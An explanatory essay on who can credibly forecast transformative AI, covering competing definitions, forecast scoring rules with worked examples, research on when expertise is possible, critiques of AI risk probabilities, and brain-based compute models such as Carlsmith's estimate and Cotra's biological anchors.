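# Who is qualified to forecast transformative AI, and how forecasting expertise can be established

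## What a forecast of transformative AI requires, and why no credential covers it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, spent several years producing technical reports on when it might arrive, to help decide what to fund. It is less clear who should make such forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then the grant-maker's co-chief executive, wrote in his 2021 essay *AI Timelines* that the topic has no "field" of experts devoted to it, and that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert.

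He made a forecast anyway, and argued for acting on such estimates before any consensus forms. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Forecasts on this subject often give probabilities for several dates, and quoting only the 50% year omits most of that information. Two people can agree on 50% by 2060 while one gives a 10% chance for the next fifteen years and the other gives 1%.

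### The event itself

The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gives a rough definition (the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions) and a more detailed one with three alternative conditions. Under the detailed definition, AI would count if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that brings about such a transition. It would also count if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Finally, it would count if a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared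 four definitions then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.

Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that readers also tend to picture far too small a change. The phrase "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Someone who forecasts "transformative AI by 2035" may only have in mind a decade of rapid change in the software industry.

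Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. It has no standard test, so each forecast has to choose its own. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in circulation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by the researchers. The definitions range from OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" to the automation of nearly all AI research. The choice of definition can even determine whether AGI is still in the future. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small online poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Of them, 22.3% said that such systems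 already exist, and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build them.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when they expect high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as arriving "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore work where being human is the point, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Two looser definitions share the initials. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's earlier survey, which Karnofsky relied on in 2016, required machines to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used "human-level machine intelligence" for machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person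 paid to do them. The definitions are easy to mix up, and Sarma and colleagues at one point use Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe a result from the AI Impacts survey.

Wording can move the answer by decades. The AI Impacts surveys also ask about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that full automation was also expected much later than HLMI in the first round, with a 50% chance only after 122 years. The gap persists in the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026)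 gives the two dates as 2042 and 2098.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. The full-automation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through these examples may have shifted respondents' expectations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have answered a question about feasibility as if it were about adoption.

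Transformative AI also differs from AGI and HLMI in being defined by its effects on the world rather than by what machines can do. On Karnofsky's account, a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. HLMI could also exist inside one company for some time and change little outside it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, then it goes into widely used products, and then productivity, jobs or security measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. After American factories began to adopt electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. AI may spread faster, given that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.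 A forecaster of transformative AI has to estimate how quickly AI will spread, and knowing how to train a model is little help with that.

### Seven questions and their disciplines

Karnofsky listed the questions that the technical reports had taken up, with the disciplines each one draws on.

| Question | Disciplines |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
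| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What can one estimate from nothing more than the years, researchers and money spent on AI so far? | Philosophy, probability |
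| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What has hype about AI been like in the past? | History |

AI appears in four of the seven rows, each time alongside another field. That is one reason to doubt that AI researchers can settle the matter alone, and Karnofsky explicitly rejected relying only on them. Open Philanthropy chose its outside reviewers along the same divisions. Machine-learning researchers reviewed the report on training costs, neuroscientists the one on the brain's computation, economists the one on explosive growth, and academics who work on uncertainty or probability the one that used minimal information. Karnofsky then weighed the reports against one another himself, a step that no discipline covers. He thought the whole exercise was closer to election forecasting than to academic political science.

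A field can combine several disciplines and still have experts, as medicine does with chemistry, anatomy and statistics. But a medical degree certifies that someone has practised the combination under supervision, on patients whose outcomes could be observed. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so nobody has been able to check which way of combining the seven answers gives the best forecast. A degree in the subject of one row is some evidence that a person can answer that row, but little evidence that they can forecast the total.

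### Three senses of "qualified"

Three things could qualify someone to forecast transformative AI. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as how training works, what neurons compute, and why economies speed up. The second is a record of past probability forecasts on questions whose answers are now known, so that anyone can score them. The third is a model that states its assumptions and shows how they lead to the forecast, so that readers can criticize it or try different numbers without having to trust its maker.

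Machine-learning researchers have the knowledge described in four rows of the table. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Karnofsky suspected in 2016 that most survey answers were off-the-cuff, with little attempt to break the question into parts. If he was right, most respondents weren't using a model either. Neuroscientists can claim knowledge of a narrower part of the question. Economists understand growth and have formal models of it that anyone can examine, but those models depend on someone else's estimate of what AI will be able to do.

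Superforecasters have a track record in forecasting, since tournament organisers select them for top accuracy on past questions, mostly about world politics and economics. But they can be selected without knowing how a neural network learns.

Another group forecasts AI as its main work. Ajeya Cotra built the Biological Anchors model for Open Philanthropy, and organisations such as Epoch AI and METR track computing power and what AI systems can do. These forecasters have considerable knowledge and the best claim to models that others can inspect. Cotra's model drew thoughtful critiques, but Sarma and colleagues found no systematic independent replication or adversarial stress test of it or of Tom Davidson's later model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research.

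Leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, because their firms hold the most informative data on how much AI already speeds up AI research. They also have a large stake in what investors believe. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. People can soon check such a near-term prediction, provided they agree on what counts as Nobel level. AI systems are the newest candidate forecasters. Researchers can test a system on thousands of questions, so it can build a track record far faster than any person could, as long as the answers were not already in its training data.

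According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh a forecasting record against knowledge of AI when the subject is AGI. The data do not yet settle whether AI researchers should rank above superforecasters on this subject, or the other way round, so any such ranking is a judgement.

### How to score a probability

Of the three qualifications, only a track record can be scored numerically. A single probability is hard to fault, because events given a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. Over many questions, though, a forecaster's calibration can be checked, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen.

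Scoring rules turn the same material into one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. The log score is the average logarithm, here the natural logarithm, of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is also 0, but all other scores are negative, and closer to 0 is better.

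Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, and five yes-or-no questions that have since resolved. Ana is bold and Ben is cautious.

| Question | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Squared gap | Log | Ben's forecast | Squared gap | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| 2 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 40% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
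| 4 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.511 |
| 5 | No | 95% | 0.9025 | −2.996 | 60% | 0.36 | −0.916 |
| Average | | | 0.1825 | −0.640 | | 0.2000 | −0.592 |

On question 5, for instance, Ana gave 95% to something that did not happen, so her squared gap is 0.95² = 0.9025. She had left 5% for the actual outcome, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996.

Ana has the better Brier score and Ben has the better log score. Both beat a person who says 50% every time, who would get 0.25 and −0.693. The two scores rank them differently only because the log score penalizes Ana's one confident mistake far more heavily. If she had said 99% (and 1% on question 2), her Brier score would worsen only slightly, to 0.196, while her log score would drop to −0.929. If she had claimed certainty on all five, her Brier score would be exactly 0.2, the same as Ben's, and her log score would be minus infinity.

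Under both rules, Ana's expected score is best when she states the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability p and states q, her expected squared gap is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(q − p), so it is smallest when q = p. The expected log score is also best at q = p.

Calibration alone can mislead, because a forecaster can achieve it by knowing only how often such events happen, not which ones will. Three of the five events happened, so someone who had said 60% on every question would be perfectly calibrated here but have a Brier score of 0.24, worse than Ana's or Ben's. Five questions are also too few to show whether Ana is overconfident or Ben underconfident, although they look that way because each leaned the right way on four of the five, or 80%. A forecaster whose 95% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still make at least one mistake in five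 about 23% of the time, and one whose 60% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will get four or more right about a third of the time.

The question of whether transformative AI arrives by 2036 will eventually add only one row to a table like this one, so a forecaster's track record on the subject has to come from other questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on next year's test scores but badly calibrated on when machines reach human level.

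## When expertise is possible, and whether this subject allows it

Professionals often judge by intuition, which ranges from excellent to worthless. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), tries to explain why. The two started from opposing views. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and needed no other, because they recognised the situation from earlier fires. Kahneman had once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

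Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, so the environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Both were true for nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases found that they were responding to real signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

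People can develop skill in an environment that is regular but still leaves a lot to chance, such as poker. But Kahneman and Klein think people learn almost nothing from experience about the future price of a single share, or about long-term politics. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. They think the task itself is impossible, because the twentieth century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, and nobody can say how.

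Skill also tends to be limited to the tasks someone has practised. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and then feel equally confident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They can't notice the difference because a sound intuition and a baseless one feel alike. Machine-learning researchers are at risk of the same mistake, because they soon learn whether a training run worked, but that feedback doesn't show whether their forecasts for 2045 are any good.

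### Next year's scores and the transformation itself

James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained differences in expert performance between professions by the tasks they involve. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they do some tasks well and others badly. Eight of the features he found favourable to expertise apply to AI forecasts roughly as follows.

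| Feature that favours expertise | Next year's benchmark scores | Arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | Partly: the test does, the models don't | No |
| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Mostly, though companies choose what to train | No: it also depends on investors, governments and users |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Mostly: a published score | No: definitions differ |
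| Outcomes are predictable | Fairly, while a trend holds | Unknown |
| The task repeats | Yes, many times a year | No |
| Feedback is available | Within a year | Not before the event |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes, but nobody has tested how to recombine them |
| Decision aids are common | Yes: trend lines | Models exist, without a record |

It therefore seems that people could learn to forecast next year's scores well. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The forecaster then has to start again with a new test.

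A simple trend line may also forecast as well as a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Rules do well in noisy environments because they use weak cues consistently, while people given the same case twice often give different answers. But a rule needs a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Benchmarks partly provide these. For transformative AI, the similar cases are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are too few to support a reliable rule.

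Forecasting transformative AI is slightly less hopeless than forecasting long-term politics. Sarma and colleagues argue that some of the inputs have predictive value. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have been fairly regular so far. But they observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. We would expect such disagreement if nobody has had the chance to learn which cues matter.

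Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, forecasts of imminent AI can attract money that brings AI closer, so a forecaster may turn out right partly because investors believed the forecast. Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity and list it among the limitations of current methods.

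All of this counts more against intuitive forecasts than against forecasts derived from a well-tested theory. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon could rely on physics, even though they had no earlier landings to learn from.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

Most people who use AI forecasts can't check the theory or the intuition behind them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the rival experts give, agreement from other experts, other experts' opinions of the rivals (including their credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

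A layperson usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something from the course of a debate. If one side keeps answering the other's points and its own points go unanswered, that side probably knows more, although a practised debater can create the same impression. Specialist AI forecasters have an advantage here because they publish their models, whereas a survey respondent who gives only a year hasn't offered an argument.

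Agreement matters less than it seems to. Suppose that an expert, X, would believe a certain claim 70% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Learning that X believes it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which takes someone who started at 50% up to 70%. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds go up by another factor of 2.33, to a probability of 84%. In general Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

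P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

If a person is as likely to agree with an expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right, their agreement adds no evidence, and a thousand more such followers would add none either. Specialist AI forecasters are a small group who read one another's work, so ten of them who agree are weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. There are far more machine-learning researchers, but Goldman points out that people in one field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few colleagues.

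Credentials are also a form of agreement, because the people who award them vouch that the holder has mastered the field's methods. The title of superforecaster is unusual because it is based on forecasting scores. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly as superior, reproducible performance, while some researchers only ask peers whom they rate highly.

Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can't detect it by asking another member of the field. Researchers who thought AI would never amount to much mostly chose other careers, and a specialist AI forecaster's job depends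 on people caring when AI will arrive. Superforecasters have less at stake in this subject.

Track records may be the best evidence of expertise, in Goldman's view, because a layperson can often check an answer that only an expert could have given in advance. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Superforecasters have the strongest track records, and most machine-learning researchers have none. However, superforecasters' records are mostly on subjects other than AI, whereas an astronomer's record consists of eclipse predictions. Specialist AI forecasters can build a more relevant record by making short-term predictions about AI.

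### Knowing a field without practising it

Superforecasters and many AI forecasters have never trained a large model. In *Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) offer a way to think about how much that matters by distinguishing contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it. An American Scientist review of their later book gives Collins himself as the prototype of interactional expertise. Through long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could neither run the experiments nor do the mathematics.

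*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on that book, lists the lower levels of expertise. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", like knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. Next is popular understanding, followed by knowledge from reading a field's own papers. Someone with only that knowledge may not know which papers people in the field take seriously. A superforecaster new to AI probably starts at one of these levels.

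Machine-learning researchers have contributory expertise, but in a narrower area than their title suggests. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have nothing special to offer on technical questions outside their own specialism, and that the public has often been misled into thinking they do. On that view, someone who designs image classifiers has no special authority on chip manufacturing or economic growth. A specialist AI forecaster may contribute to none of these fields but be able to talk to people in all of them, which is arguably the most useful position for a question that spans so many disciplines.

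Collins could test his understanding of gravitational waves against a "core-set" of physicists who knew the answers, or at least knew exactly what they were arguing about, but no such group exists for the date of transformative AI. Collins and Evans also found that scientists just outside a core-set tend to be more certain than those inside it, because they hear about the work through summaries that leave out the doubts. AI forecasters who rely on other people's results risk being too certain for the same reason in every discipline they draw on.

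### The case against using the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that on some questions about AI, nobody's estimate deserves weight. They wrote about the probability that AI causes human extinction, not about when transformative AI will arrive. They say that a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these works for extinction.

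Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have compared extinction by AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A theory could make up for the missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often larger ones occur. Nobody knows of a similar relation for technological progress and the way governments handle it.

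Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters debate existential risks for months. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, with no quantitative models to support it.

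Track records may be too short to show whom to believe about rare events. In one thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G overstates every rarer risk. It would take an estimated number of forecasts on the order of a hundred million with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better score.

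Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, G's expected loss is about ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so its average over all questions is about ε² and ε³, respectively. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish this average loss from noise grows as the inverse square of the loss, which is 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

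Those totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough, in principle, to catch someone who exaggerates rare risks. In practice, it would be hard to find a thousand unrelated rare events that are enough like an AI catastrophe for the result to be relevant.

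Much of this argument is weaker for questions of timing, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge. They regard forecasts of AI milestones as more achievable and accept that success on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. Most timing forecasts also avoid the problem with tiny probabilities, since a forecast such as 50% by 2060 is far from zero. But timing forecasts still lack a theory to support them. Some models of when AGI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid estimates.

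Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry about milestones is how they are defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought that a result on those exams would mean little for policy. Defining a milestone precisely enough to score forecasts may therefore mean that the question is no longer about transformation.

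The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused the pair of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. The accusation is mistaken, because they accept that unique events can be given probabilities and object only that these particular probabilities lack support. Molly Hickman, who disclosed that she works for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or distant events are useful and can inform policy too. The forum's automatic summary of her post also mentions accountability, since people who state probabilities about AI progress let others see who is consistently accurate. This is a good argument for forecasting next year's milestones, but a poor one for forecasting extinction.

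A reader commenting on the original essay asked how its authors can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle is about government, so it has less force for a private funder using forecasts to decide how to spend its own money, which they don't object to. Sarma and colleagues would have governments treat forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. Such planning needs plausible forecasts more than accurate ones, so it gives little help in deciding which forecaster to believe.

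### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Where outcomes do arrive, the next obstacle is luck. Suppose that two people answer the same questions and that one is truly better, by 0.02 on the Brier score. (Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters of the earlier example, were 0.0175 apart.) The gap between them varies from question to question, and 0.2 is a reasonable figure for its standard deviation. After n questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.2/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If the measured gap comes out at exactly 0.02, the interval excludes zero once

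1.96 × 0.2/√n < 0.02, which means √n > 19.6 and n > 384.

So the comparison takes about 385 questions, far more than the XPT has resolved on AI. Even with that many, the measured gap will fall below 0.02 about half the time, and the comparison won't clearly identify the better forecaster. For an 80% chance of a clear result, 1.96 must be replaced with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which raises the number of questions to about 785. If the true gap were 0.01 instead of 0.02, both question counts would quadruple.

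These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. For example, two forecasters might answer ten questions, each on whether any model will pass a threshold on a different benchmark by December. One unusually strong model released in October could resolve most of them as "yes", and the forecaster who was more optimistic about AI would win all of those for the same reason.

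If the gaps on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the questions are worth only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose 400 questions fall into 40 unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group. Each group is then worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent questions, and the whole set is worth about 108. A weak correlation across all the questions reduces the total more. At 0.05, the 400 questions are worth about 19 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation would never bring the total above 20. Adding more benchmarks that resolve in the same December therefore helps very little. Spreading questions over different years helps more, because a surprise in one year need not repeat in the next, but those questions take years to resolve.

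## Estimates from machine learning and neuroscience

Until forecasters build track records, their credibility depends largely on models that others can inspect. The best-known forecasting models of the early 2020s start from the human brain because it is proof that a physical system can do the intellectual work people do. These models measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and total FLOP measures the computation used to train an AI system.

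### What neuroscientists can estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do any task the brain can do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. A shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the arithmetic.

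The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On the estimates he finds most plausible, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, a computer needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It must also compute whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, this takes another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little.

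Neuroscientists can supply cell counts and, with less certainty, firing rates. They know much less about which details of the brain a computer could leave out, because they can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally. Some of the experts found Carlsmith's range reasonable, but others were sceptical. One very detailed model of a single neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

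Another of Carlsmith's methods starts from EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to match that speed. To scale this up to a whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does similar work, and how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", were 1% of the visual cortex (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) and a factor of 100. Together they give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

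Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing information takes energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP per second. But the brain may not compute in anything like standard FLOP, so Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight. His last method infers computing power from how fast the brain moves information, and he hadn't vetted the resulting estimates.

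Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts less than a 10% chance on more than 10²¹ being necessary. He is estimating an amount that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares this to studying an old bridge to see how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The answer may be 100,000, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

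These probabilities are Carlsmith's own synthesis. He warns that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample and that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. The neuroscience narrows the range considerably, but Carlsmith, a philosopher, had to decide how to weigh the methods, and neuroscientists had no consensus for him to adopt.

### Why passing a lifetime's computation settled nothing

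A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or almost 32 years. This is an intuitive but possibly misleading estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level AI.

AI developers passed that figure several years ago. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Epoch AI figures according to which the computation available for leading training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. Four years of growth at that rate, starting from PaLM, would bring the largest runs of 2026 to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or the computation of 400 human lifetimes. The fact that PaLM did not transform the world is hardly evidence against Carlsmith's estimate.

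His figure is for running a finished system that has the right software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an older image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. The lifetime estimate also assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a child, and it leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Even if those simplifications are accepted, Carlsmith's range of speeds puts the estimate anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3 had passed the low end in 2020, and PaLM was still well short of the high end.

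### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used Carlsmith's estimate as one input to a forecast of transformative AI (TAI). Her model has four parts: how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how much developers will spend. The forecast is the date when developers can afford the computation they need.

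For the first part, Cotra mostly imagined a neural network about as large as the brain and used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the network does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second. Cotra set it at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, to allow for the limitations of 2020's network designs. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for managing a company. N is the number of horizons' worth of data that training requires. It grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), for which Cotra's central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴.

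Suppose the network needs one horizon of data per parameter. With a one-second horizon, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With a one-year horizon, about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it takes about 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's own medians run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon, which she calls her "biggest source of uncertainty". She drew on Carlsmith's neuroscience for F and on machine-learning research into how data needs grow with network size for N, but she could not get H from either field.

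She therefore spread her bets over six "anchors", which Epoch AI summarised in 2022.

| Anchor | Computation that training is assumed to need | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
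| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

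Cotra's lifetime anchor is ten thousand times the 10²⁴ that a simple calculation gives. She went higher partly because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A low figure would also have implied a very substantial chance that the computation behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, was already enough for transformative AI. This correction is sensible, but it comes from experience with AI systems, not from neuroscience. The weights are Cotra's own judgement, and no discipline could have provided them.

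For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a measurement by two machine-learning researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 network could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less training computation, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that it would halve only every two to three years for a transformative system, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet work directly on a transformative task. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

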